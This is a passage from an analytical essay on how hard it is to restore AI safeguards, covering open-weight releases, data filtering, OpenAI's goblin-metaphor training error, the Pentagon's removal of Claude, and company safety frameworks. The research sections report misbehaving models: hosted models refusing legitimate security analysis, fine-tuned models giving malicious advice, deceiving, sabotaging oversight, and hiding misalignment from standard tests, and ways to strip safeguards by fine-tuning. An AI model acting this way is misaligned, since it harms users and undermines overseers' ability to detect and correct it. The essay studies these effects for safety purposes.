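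A model does not lose abilities as it ages, and more people will be able to run a large one if the hardware it needs gets cheaper. Commey notes that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run it. This keeps most people from using the weights, even though they are free to download.

Better data support the reply that open models soon match closed ones anyway. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been on average four months behind the best closed ones on its combined index of capabilities. The gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lag is longer in cyber capabilities, where the newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*,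 is six to seven months. Commey cites the UK's AI Security Institute for an estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025.

If a company published its best weights by mistake today, it would bring the risk forward by about four months, and somewhat more for hacking, because a comparable open model would have appeared by then anyway. This limits the harm from any single release, which is why developers and regulators argue about marginal risk.

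But the reply works only because other developers keep making irreversible releases of their own. It also weakens section 1's claim that safeguards on hosted models are easy to restore. A host can put a filter back within a day, but a determined user can switch to an open model with the abilities the hosted one had four months ago. The restored filter then affects only people who do not switch.

The remaining reply is that openness helps defenders. They can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on their own computers, which keeps sensitive data private and makes them less dependent on a few companies. Commey cites Hugging Face's investigation of an intrusion in July 2026. Commercial hosted models refused to analyse the attack material because their safeguards flagged it as dangerous, so the team finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Nobody compared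 the two kinds of model side by side, so the case does not show how often this happens or how much the open model contributed.

Attackers benefit as well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that an attacker needs only one exploit while a defender has to guard every route, and cites an early poll of experts that leans towards offence in the short term. Finding a flaw also doesn't help a defender until somebody installs the fix. Even if defenders gain more overall, which would be a reason to think a release wise, the release would be no easier to undo, and a company that judged wrongly still couldn't correct its mistake.

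### Protections that survive release

Because users can drop external filters and undo refusal training, some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model itself. Developers filter it out of the pretraining data, the enormous body of text from which a model learns most of what it knows. A user who later undoes the model's refusal training can then get little dangerous information from it.

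*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the best-known test of the idea on language models. Its filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments), which fits the tenfold advantage over later protections that Bengio and colleagues report. *Deep Ignorance* itself raises the question of whether that is enough. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, so 300 million is well under a thousandth of that amount, and a well-funded group could afford more. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) put the filtering at less than 1% of the computing used in training, although the filter also removed many harmless documents.

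*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the result to biology, using models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion weights and removed various sets of viral proteins from the data. In models with at least 35 million weights, filtering out viral proteins worsened performance on tasks involving viruses but not on other proteins. The effect was stronger in the larger models, which is encouraging because one worry about filtering is that bigger models will infer the missing knowledge from the remaining data. The researchers still describe protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

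Filtering training data has had mixed results elsewhere. Casper and colleagues report that it did not work when OpenAI's researchers tried it on gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, and suggest that the details of the method matter. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and poorly for narrow topics and general tendencies such as toxicity. It would therefore have done little about the risk that Microsoft's missed test was meant to catch. Hacking is also difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge, so removing it would deprive defenders of the benefit claimed above. Ethayarajh doubts that removing harmful data makes a model well-behaved, and thinks such a model might not recognise when someone is using it for harm.

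Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can realistically aim only to make removal difficult. Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to act on warning signs at a lower level of capability than developers of hosted models, because open-model developers can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, publishes open-weight models itself.

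Filtering training data has the same constraint. A developer has to decide what to remove before the most expensive stage of training, and may not learn that the filter failed until that stage is over. Fixing the failure can then require retraining the model from scratch, and the new version protects only the people who use it.

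## OpenAI's creature metaphors: a training error that reached later models

OpenAI runs the GPT models behind ChatGPT on its own computers, so it can change or withdraw one without leaving downloaded copies in use. Even so, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, kept mentioning goblins, a habit that came from a feature OpenAI had withdrawn the month before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit through several versions of the model. It documents a case that supports section 1's claim that training carries over, which until now rested on ordinary engineering practice.

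OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to count those too. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not publish how common the words were before, and it did not find the increase alarming. The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked for a cause.

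### How one personality's reward reached every answer

ChatGPT let users choose its personality. One option, Nerdy, came with an instruction to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instruction explained part of this, but OpenAI had also trained the model on a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers containing the creature words with answers to the same tasks without them. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the Nerdy signal tended to score the creature answers higher. OpenAI had not meant to reward goblins, but they happened to appear in the kind of playful metaphor that scored well.

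A third of the mentions still came from answers outside the Nerdy personality, where this reward had never applied. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instruction, and their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion either way. The same weights produce every personality, so adjusting them for one could change the others.

Reuse of the model's own answers then amplified the habit. The loop runs roughly like this:

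1. The reward signal favours playful answers, and some of the high-scoring ones mention goblins.
2. Training makes such answers more likely, so the model's next batch of practice answers contains more goblins.
3. Developers reuse some practice answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the text in front of it.
4. A model that learns from those examples mentions goblins more readily, including in conversations where the reward never applied.
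5. Its answers can in turn become examples for the next round.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company did not report training the same model with and without those examples, which would settle the matter. The loop is therefore a reconstruction, though a well-informed one, since OpenAI could see all the data.

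### What remained after OpenAI removed the cause

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

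Employees noticed the creature metaphors as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction there. It told the model never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the request, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The model came out in the week before OpenAI's post of 29 April, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

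The instruction did not change the model's weights. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous models, ran GPT-5.5 without the instruction and saw more goblins, gremlins and trolls in the answers. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex with the goblin instructions deleted, for users who wanted the creatures back.

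The error was harmless, and OpenAI had not relaxed any safeguard, since none had existed against goblin metaphors. The case shows that a trait can pass between model generations in a real product, and that removing its source does not remove the trait from a model already in training. It doesn't show that a dangerous trait would spread as far. Developers test models for help with weapons before release but don't test for goblin metaphors, and OpenAI could leave the November finding alone for four months because it did not matter.

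But a habit of mentioning goblins is also about the easiest trait to trace, because a word search will find it. A word search won't reveal that a model has become slightly too agreeable, or slightly readier to help with something it should refuse. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more, and a single case that a company chose to publish can't show how often such things happen. OpenAI also found that some training runs had broken its rule against grading a model's reasoning, but it saw no clear lasting effect and reported that GPT-5.5 was unaffected.

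### Traits that pass through data without showing

OpenAI's filter removed text containing the creature words. A 2025 result from Cloud and colleagues suggests that such a filter is inadequate. They told a "teacher" model to love cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student had never seen the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes chose the cat. They called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

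Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the design on small open-weight models with 10,000 number sequences per dataset. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 on their open-weight models. At other ranks, Nief and colleagues got the effect for more animals, including eagles. The effect faded at very low or very high ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

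The effect also depended heavily on whether the test began with the same standing instruction as the training. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the rate was 50.4% when the test began with the training instruction and 12.9% when it began with none. When a different instruction was used in both training and testing, the rate was 97.9%, and it fell to 13.0% when the test omitted that instruction.

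Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour, which seems right for the models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably in OpenAI's models, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not publish how that service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the LoRA explanation applies there. In any case, the goblin metaphors could spread without a hidden channel, because the words appeared openly in the fine-tuning data.

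When one model learns from another, the choice of teacher may matter more than the text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) describes an experiment on a student model that harmful examples had already trained to give harmful answers. The researchers then trained the student on a well-behaved teacher's predictions for 800 of those same examples, and its harmful answers fell to nearly zero. If this holds in larger systems, a developer can undo much of a trait carried over from an earlier model by going back to a clean teacher, while keeping the affected model as the teacher may pass the trait on even through text that looks clean.

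### Narrow training that spreads into broad misbehaviour

Traits can also spread from one kind of task to another, which matters more for safeguards than a fondness for cats. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In their tests, a model trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did one whose users had asked for the flawed code for teaching purposes, so the apparent intent behind the bad code seemed to matter.

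Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and training on each one led to broad misbehaviour. One version trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misaligned answers in every model and field it tested, at rates between 16.67% and 35.00%.

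One experiment by Wang and colleagues closely resembles what happened with the goblins. They trained o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, with a reward signal that favoured wrong answers on narrow topics. The model became broadly misaligned even though its training provided only scores, with no examples of bad behaviour to copy.

To explain the spread, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features. They found one feature that responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model suppressed them. On their account, a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and training it on bad answers in one narrow area brings out a character who would give such answers, along with that character's other behaviour.

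Most of these experiments use far more bad data than a careless developer would. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the model misbehaved on their tests only once bad health advice made up 25% of the data, or bad code 75%, but the feature for dubious characters became more active at 5%. The team also trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, which is probably closer to what happens when a rule is relaxed in practice. That model did not become broadly malicious, but it deceived more and sabotaged oversight more.

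### How much retraining reverses

The same researchers tried to repair GPT-4o after the insecure-code training. Thirty-five steps of further training on secure code, with four examples in each, cut the misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, a different subject, cut them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues warn that their result applies to this type of misalignment and not to every kind.

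Retraining that repairs a misaligned model may be as easy to undo as the misalignment was. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a misaligned model that recovered within 40 examples of safe financial advice and then resisted a second attempt to misalign it. It resisted because the safe examples were much longer than the harmful ones. Once the researchers corrected for that difference, they could misalign the model again.

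A more serious problem is that standard tests may miss misalignment that remains after retraining. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. At most 0.1% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When they asked for answers formatted as Python code, which resembled the original training, the rate was 0.41%, compared with zero for a model without the insecure-code training. The effect is small, at roughly ten answers out of 2,400, and came from two of the eight questions.

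The same team found much more misalignment when they mixed the bad examples with the good ones instead of retraining afterwards. With insecure code as 20% of the data, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly normal on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt resembled code. GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. A mixture is closer to what happens in a company, where a few bad examples end up among many good ones.

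Another precaution can hide the problem in the same way. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it as part of its own character. Dubiński and colleagues applied this to data that had led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler in 31% of its answers. With no standing instruction, the inoculated model did so in no more than 1% of answers in most runs. With the training instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%.

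This means that clean training afterwards removes far more of a fault than dilution does, and that a company restoring a safeguard needs to test it under conditions like those of the faulty training. OpenAI's numbers show that creature words fell at once when it withdrew the Nerdy personality, because the prompt that brought them out most often was gone, but GPT-5.5 had learned the habit anyway.

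### Drift back towards earlier training

The restored safeguard can itself wear off. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, gave an early theoretical reason for this, which they call elasticity. They treat a model as a way of compressing its training data: the better it predicts a text, the shorter the code it needs to store it. Let D₁ be the enormous pretraining dataset, D₂ the much smaller dataset for safety training, and D₃ a still smaller set of new examples that somebody adds later. Their theorem relates the damage that the new examples do to the model's fit on the other two:

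dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses each dataset, and Θ means "in proportion to". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times the size of the safety data, a little further training worsens the fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as fast as it changes the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in a row under the same pull, where the weaker spring stretches more.

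The theorem depends on idealised assumptions about the data and the model, so the factor of 10,000 is not a forecast. The experiments did show the general pattern, with safety behaviour declining quickly under further fine-tuning, then more slowly once the model was near its pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. The researchers also predict that more thoroughly aligned models will revert faster.

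*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this work, adds that most of the drift comes from the training examples whose target answers differ most from what the aligned model would have said. A developer who can identify these examples may be able to reduce the drift by leaving them out.

Elasticity works against bad habits as well as safeguards. OpenAI's models picked up their habit of using goblin metaphors late in training, from a small amount of data, so by this theory it should have faded as easily as a safety rule does. The quick repairs by Wang and colleagues also suggest that such habits are easy to remove. The habit most likely persisted because examples of it went back into the training data and reinforced it. If so, a company that reinstates a training rule also has to clean the data it collected while the rule was relaxed. A safeguard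 that comes only from a small amount of training at the end also has to be renewed every time the developer trains the model further.

### What it costs to go back

If a developer hosts a model and kept a copy from before the mistake, it can in principle return to that copy and train again, but this takes time. OpenAI has not published training times for these models, so apart from the GPT-4o rollback, the times below are rough inferences, mostly from release dates.

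| Way back | Rough time | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Add an instruction | Hours | The trait, wherever the instruction is missing |
| Offer an earlier version | About a day, as with GPT-4o | The trait, if that version already had it |
| Fine-tune briefly on clean examples | Days, mostly for testing | Traces in prompts that resemble the faulty training |
| Repeat the later stages of training from a saved copy | Several weeks | Whatever the data filter missed |
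| Train a new model from the beginning | Four months or more | Traits in text that earlier models wrote |

Offering an earlier version would not have helped much with the goblin metaphors. GPT-5.1 already used them, and the problem may have started even earlier. OpenAI would have had to go back at least to GPT-5, a clearly weaker model, so customers would have lost months of improvements to remove a figure of speech.

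Repeating part of the training takes at least as long as the discarded work did. GPT-5.5 reached users five or six weeks after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and its training had started before OpenAI understood the problem. A restart in mid-March would have wasted only the work done by then, while a restart after employees noticed the goblins in testing would have wasted nearly all the work. A reasonable guess for the later restart is several weeks, if the developer can keep the expensive pretraining and redo only what came after.

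The four-month figure comes from the timing of the next release, GPT-5.6. OpenAI made it generally available around 9 July 2026, according to *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. That was nearly 17 weeks after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality and about eight months after it first counted goblin mentions. If GPT-5.6 was the first model trained entirely after the fix, a replacement took about four months on OpenAI's normal schedule. A company in a hurry might manage it faster, but if GPT-5.6 reused earlier pretraining, a model trained from scratch would take longer. OpenAI's account predates GPT-5.6, so it does not show whether the habit has gone.

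Even four months is quick compared with Hanford, but it is very slow compared with the GPT-4o rollback. A rollback within a day is possible only if somebody notices the fault while an unaffected and equally useful version still exists. In November 2025 OpenAI knew how often its model mentioned goblins but not why. If it had looked for the cause then, GPT-5.5 could probably have started training on clean data.

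## Claude in the US military: removing a system that people had come to rely on

In 2026 the US military spent about seven months removing Claude, Anthropic's family of models, from its systems because Anthropic would not drop two restrictions on how the military could use it. The military relied on Claude, whereas hardly anyone relied on GPT-5.5's goblin metaphors, so OpenAI could try to remove those without disrupting its customers' work.

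### A wartime approach with no end date

On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. He did not declare an emergency, but the strategy is the closest thing to a wartime exemption among the AI cases from 2023 to 2026. The Department of War (2026) lists security approvals, testing, certification and contracting rules as possible "blockers" of AI, and tells officials to judge risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. In his view the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (models not reliably doing what people intend).

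Neither the board nor its waivers have an end date. The strategy sets no condition for restoring a waived requirement, and its rationale is open-ended too, since Hegseth expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future". Congress had to vote each time it extended the telehealth exceptions, whereas a waiver from the board can continue until somebody withdraws it.

The board can waive the many safety rules that the department writes itself, but it cannot waive laws. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes Hegseth's promise to use AI "within the laws governing the activities of the department". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy omits ethics and neither repeats nor withdraws the department's old preference for meaningful human control over the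 use of force. Commanders may therefore interpret that preference differently, or ignore it. A safeguard that lapses this way is awkward to restore because there is no decision to reverse.

Hegseth also gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, which means a supplier cannot forbid a use that the law allows. According to a source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), the term hardly matters for unclassified work, where people mostly want help with their slides. It matters a great deal on classified networks, where the military plans operations and analyses intelligence.

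### The two restrictions that Anthropic kept

The department and Anthropic had been arguing about this term since the previous autumn. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the department asked for "all lawful uses", Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

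Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still be dangerous.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, replied that federal law and Pentagon policies already barred both uses, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Congress would have to change a statute, but the department can change its own policy or let the board waive it. A contract term would still have bound the department after a policy change or waiver.

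The department had a better argument about practicality. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said the two categories had wide grey areas and the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. If so, that arrangement would work poorly in the middle of a battle.

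On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term or be declared a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, under which he might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department and other agencies that used it heavily. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

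Anthropic could not have enforced its restrictions by technical means. Once it delivers a model to the department or a contractor, it can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude on a military network falls between a hosted model and a downloadable one, because the customer controls its copy but copies do not spread. Fixing a fault means installing a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test first. The argument that a provider can tighten a safeguard within days therefore also fails for this kind of deployment, even though no weights have leaked.

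### The phase-out took seven months

Hegseth promised a "seamless transition" within six months. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which put the deadline at 1 September.

Cutting off a chatbot was quick. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, announced on the day of Trump's order that it was suspending Anthropic's models on its shared AI service. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week.

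The military had more to undo. Claude was the first AI model with approval for classified military networks, and staff had built their own tools with it. In March, Pentagon officials and contractors described the results in an article that Military Times published:

- Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that supports intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, contained prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it.
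- Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.
- Developers would lose the AI agents they had made for sifting data.
- Some people were "slow-rolling" the replacement, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay because he or she expected a settlement before the deadline.

Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that recertifying the affected systems could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. US forces were still relying on Claude in the war in Iran after the military declared Anthropic a security risk. The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic tools in use there, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

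Parts of the military moved sooner. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reports that a Marine Corps colonel had already ruled out Claude by 20 March. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September, nine days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He added that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". In early October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

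The removal took a little over seven months, about a month longer than Hegseth had allowed but much less than Saunders had estimated. His estimate was for certifying whole new systems, whereas much of the work was replacing one model inside an existing system. Other suppliers were also ready or nearly ready. The department approved xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for classified work in the same week as the ultimatum. On 1 May it announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms* (2026).

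The January strategy may also have made the switch faster. It told officials to speed up security approvals and gave the board power to waive testing rules that no statute requires. If the department used those powers on the replacements, it switched quickly partly because it checked them less.

The evidence that the removal is complete comes from the department, which has an interest in showing that it went well. However, the California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began using Anthropic's newer model Mythos in April. The statement that MeriTalk quotes makes no exception for the agency, so either the agency has stopped using Mythos or the statement is too broad.

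It is also unclear how much the military lost. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes on a private Claude subscription achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which had no agents and no access to email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the models.

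### What the staff depended on

The seven months measure how hard it was to remove a deployed AI system, not how hard it is to restore a safeguard, because in this dispute the customer wanted fewer safeguards and the supplier refused. The staff who delayed the removal were trying to keep a model that came with both restrictions. They had worked under those restrictions for about two years, and outside the contract talks Anthropic had received only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

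Section 1's argument about dependence, however, applies only if people rely on the relaxed version of a system. Nobody in the record had built a workflow on using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, since the contract ruled both out. Keeping the ban would not have taken away anything these users already had.

The case does bear on safeguards that would take a system out of service. If a test found a serious flaw in a model that the military uses for targeting, and the only safe response were to withdraw it, the department would face the same rebuilding as it did with Claude. It might also have less political will than it had here, where the president and the secretary both wanted the system gone and more than half a year still passed. But staff might cooperate more in a safety emergency, since many of them thought this order was pointless. One contractor said that career IT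 staff "think it's stupid". The hope of a settlement also slowed the removal, so the technical minimum is probably shorter than seven months.

This dependence formed quickly, which supports the argument that AI differs from earlier exemptions. Claude Gov had been in use for less than a year when Trump gave his order, whereas dependence on telehealth took years to form. But the dependence was also fairly shallow, because competing models could do similar work, and the department left once they were available. The GPT-4o case better illustrates the different sort of attachment that individual users form.

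Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model", a lesson that would apply to any supplier, whatever the merits of the dispute. The January strategy already required modular systems whose parts the department could replace quickly, and the department now intends to use several models at once. These measures are close to the fallback systems and tested transitions that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends.

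### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August, six months after Trump's order, she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process, and violated the statute behind the designation. Her evidence included an email about the contract wording that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation: "I think we are very close here."

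The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the designation under the other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On 8 April the judges refused to suspend it, weighing limited financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

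The department may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while the California ruling still blocks the wider restrictions. Neither court could have restored the two limits. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier, and her injunction did not require it to keep using Claude. The appeals court was also cautious about intervening during a war, which suggests that people who want a safeguard restored in wartime should not count on judges, although the ruling concerned procurement and not a safety rule.

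### What the other suppliers accepted

Michigan Public reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to "lawful" use before Trump gave his order. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from". This is the pressure from rivals described in section 1, but here the customer applied it by making the looser term a condition of sale.

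It is less clear that the other companies lowered their standards because a rival had done so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 27 February that he shared Anthropic's red lines, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", but Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Google's position changed over a longer period. In 2018 it withdrew from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after a damaging internal fight, and by 2026 it had accepted the lawful-use term.

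With seven suppliers on its classified networks, the department can drop any one of them more easily than it dropped Claude. This makes the department more resilient, but it also gives a supplier less leverage if it later wants to reintroduce a restriction. Military staff are also getting used to the replacements. GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, had over 800,000 users in about its first month, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Heavy early use doesn't prove dependence, but if staff do come to depend on these systems, they will be relying on ones that the department buys on any-lawful-use terms.

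### The limits that returned in June

Trump put some safeguards back within five months of the January strategy. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two directives. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. A national security memorandum of 6 June covers the government's own use of AI and overlaps with the January strategy.

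| | Strategy of 9 January | Memorandum of 6 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | The Department of War | All national security agencies |
| Testing | A possible blocker, which the board can waive unless a statute requires it | Mandatory testing, evaluation, validation and verification |
| Surveillance of Americans | Any lawful use | No unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | Any lawful use | No limit in Klare's account |
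| Suppliers' own restrictions | Contracts must allow any lawful use | The government may end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy |

Testing is the safeguard most clearly restored. The memorandum requires it of more agencies than the January strategy covered, and it comes from the president, who outranks the secretary. But it also directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment, and Klare mentions nothing that abolishes the board or cancels its waivers. Officials could still argue that a particular test is an unnecessary barrier, so whether testing is restored in practice depends on how often they make that argument.

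The surveillance clause restores much less than Anthropic had asked for. It bans only unlawful surveillance, which the any-lawful-use term already excluded, whereas Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance that the law might permit. The clause does add a presidential instruction that officials would have to defy openly to conduct unlawful surveillance.

Klare attributes the more cautious approach partly to evidence of advanced models circumventing their guardrails, which fits the counterargument that incidents bring safeguards back. He also attributes it to the quarrel with Anthropic, but that quarrel made Anthropic's own restrictions harder to restore. The administration concluded that suppliers should not set limits on military use, so a company that tried to reintroduce Anthropic's two restrictions could now lose its contract under the same memorandum that made testing mandatory.

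## Company safety policies: what happens when a rival relaxes first

The Pentagon could insist on "any lawful use" because it was the customer. Developers, not buyers, mostly decide how thoroughly to test a model and how well to guard its weights. They set these requirements in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Developers can also change these policies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have cited their competitors' conduct as a possible reason to do so.

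### The written record

OpenAI updated its policy in April 2025. The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concentrates on three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm, including biological and chemical ones. If another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote in its announcement, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions:

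1. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
3. It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Outsiders can easily check only the public acknowledgement, since OpenAI judges the other conditions itself. None of the conditions covers restoring safeguards, so OpenAI does not have to raise its own again if the rival later adds the missing one. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks.

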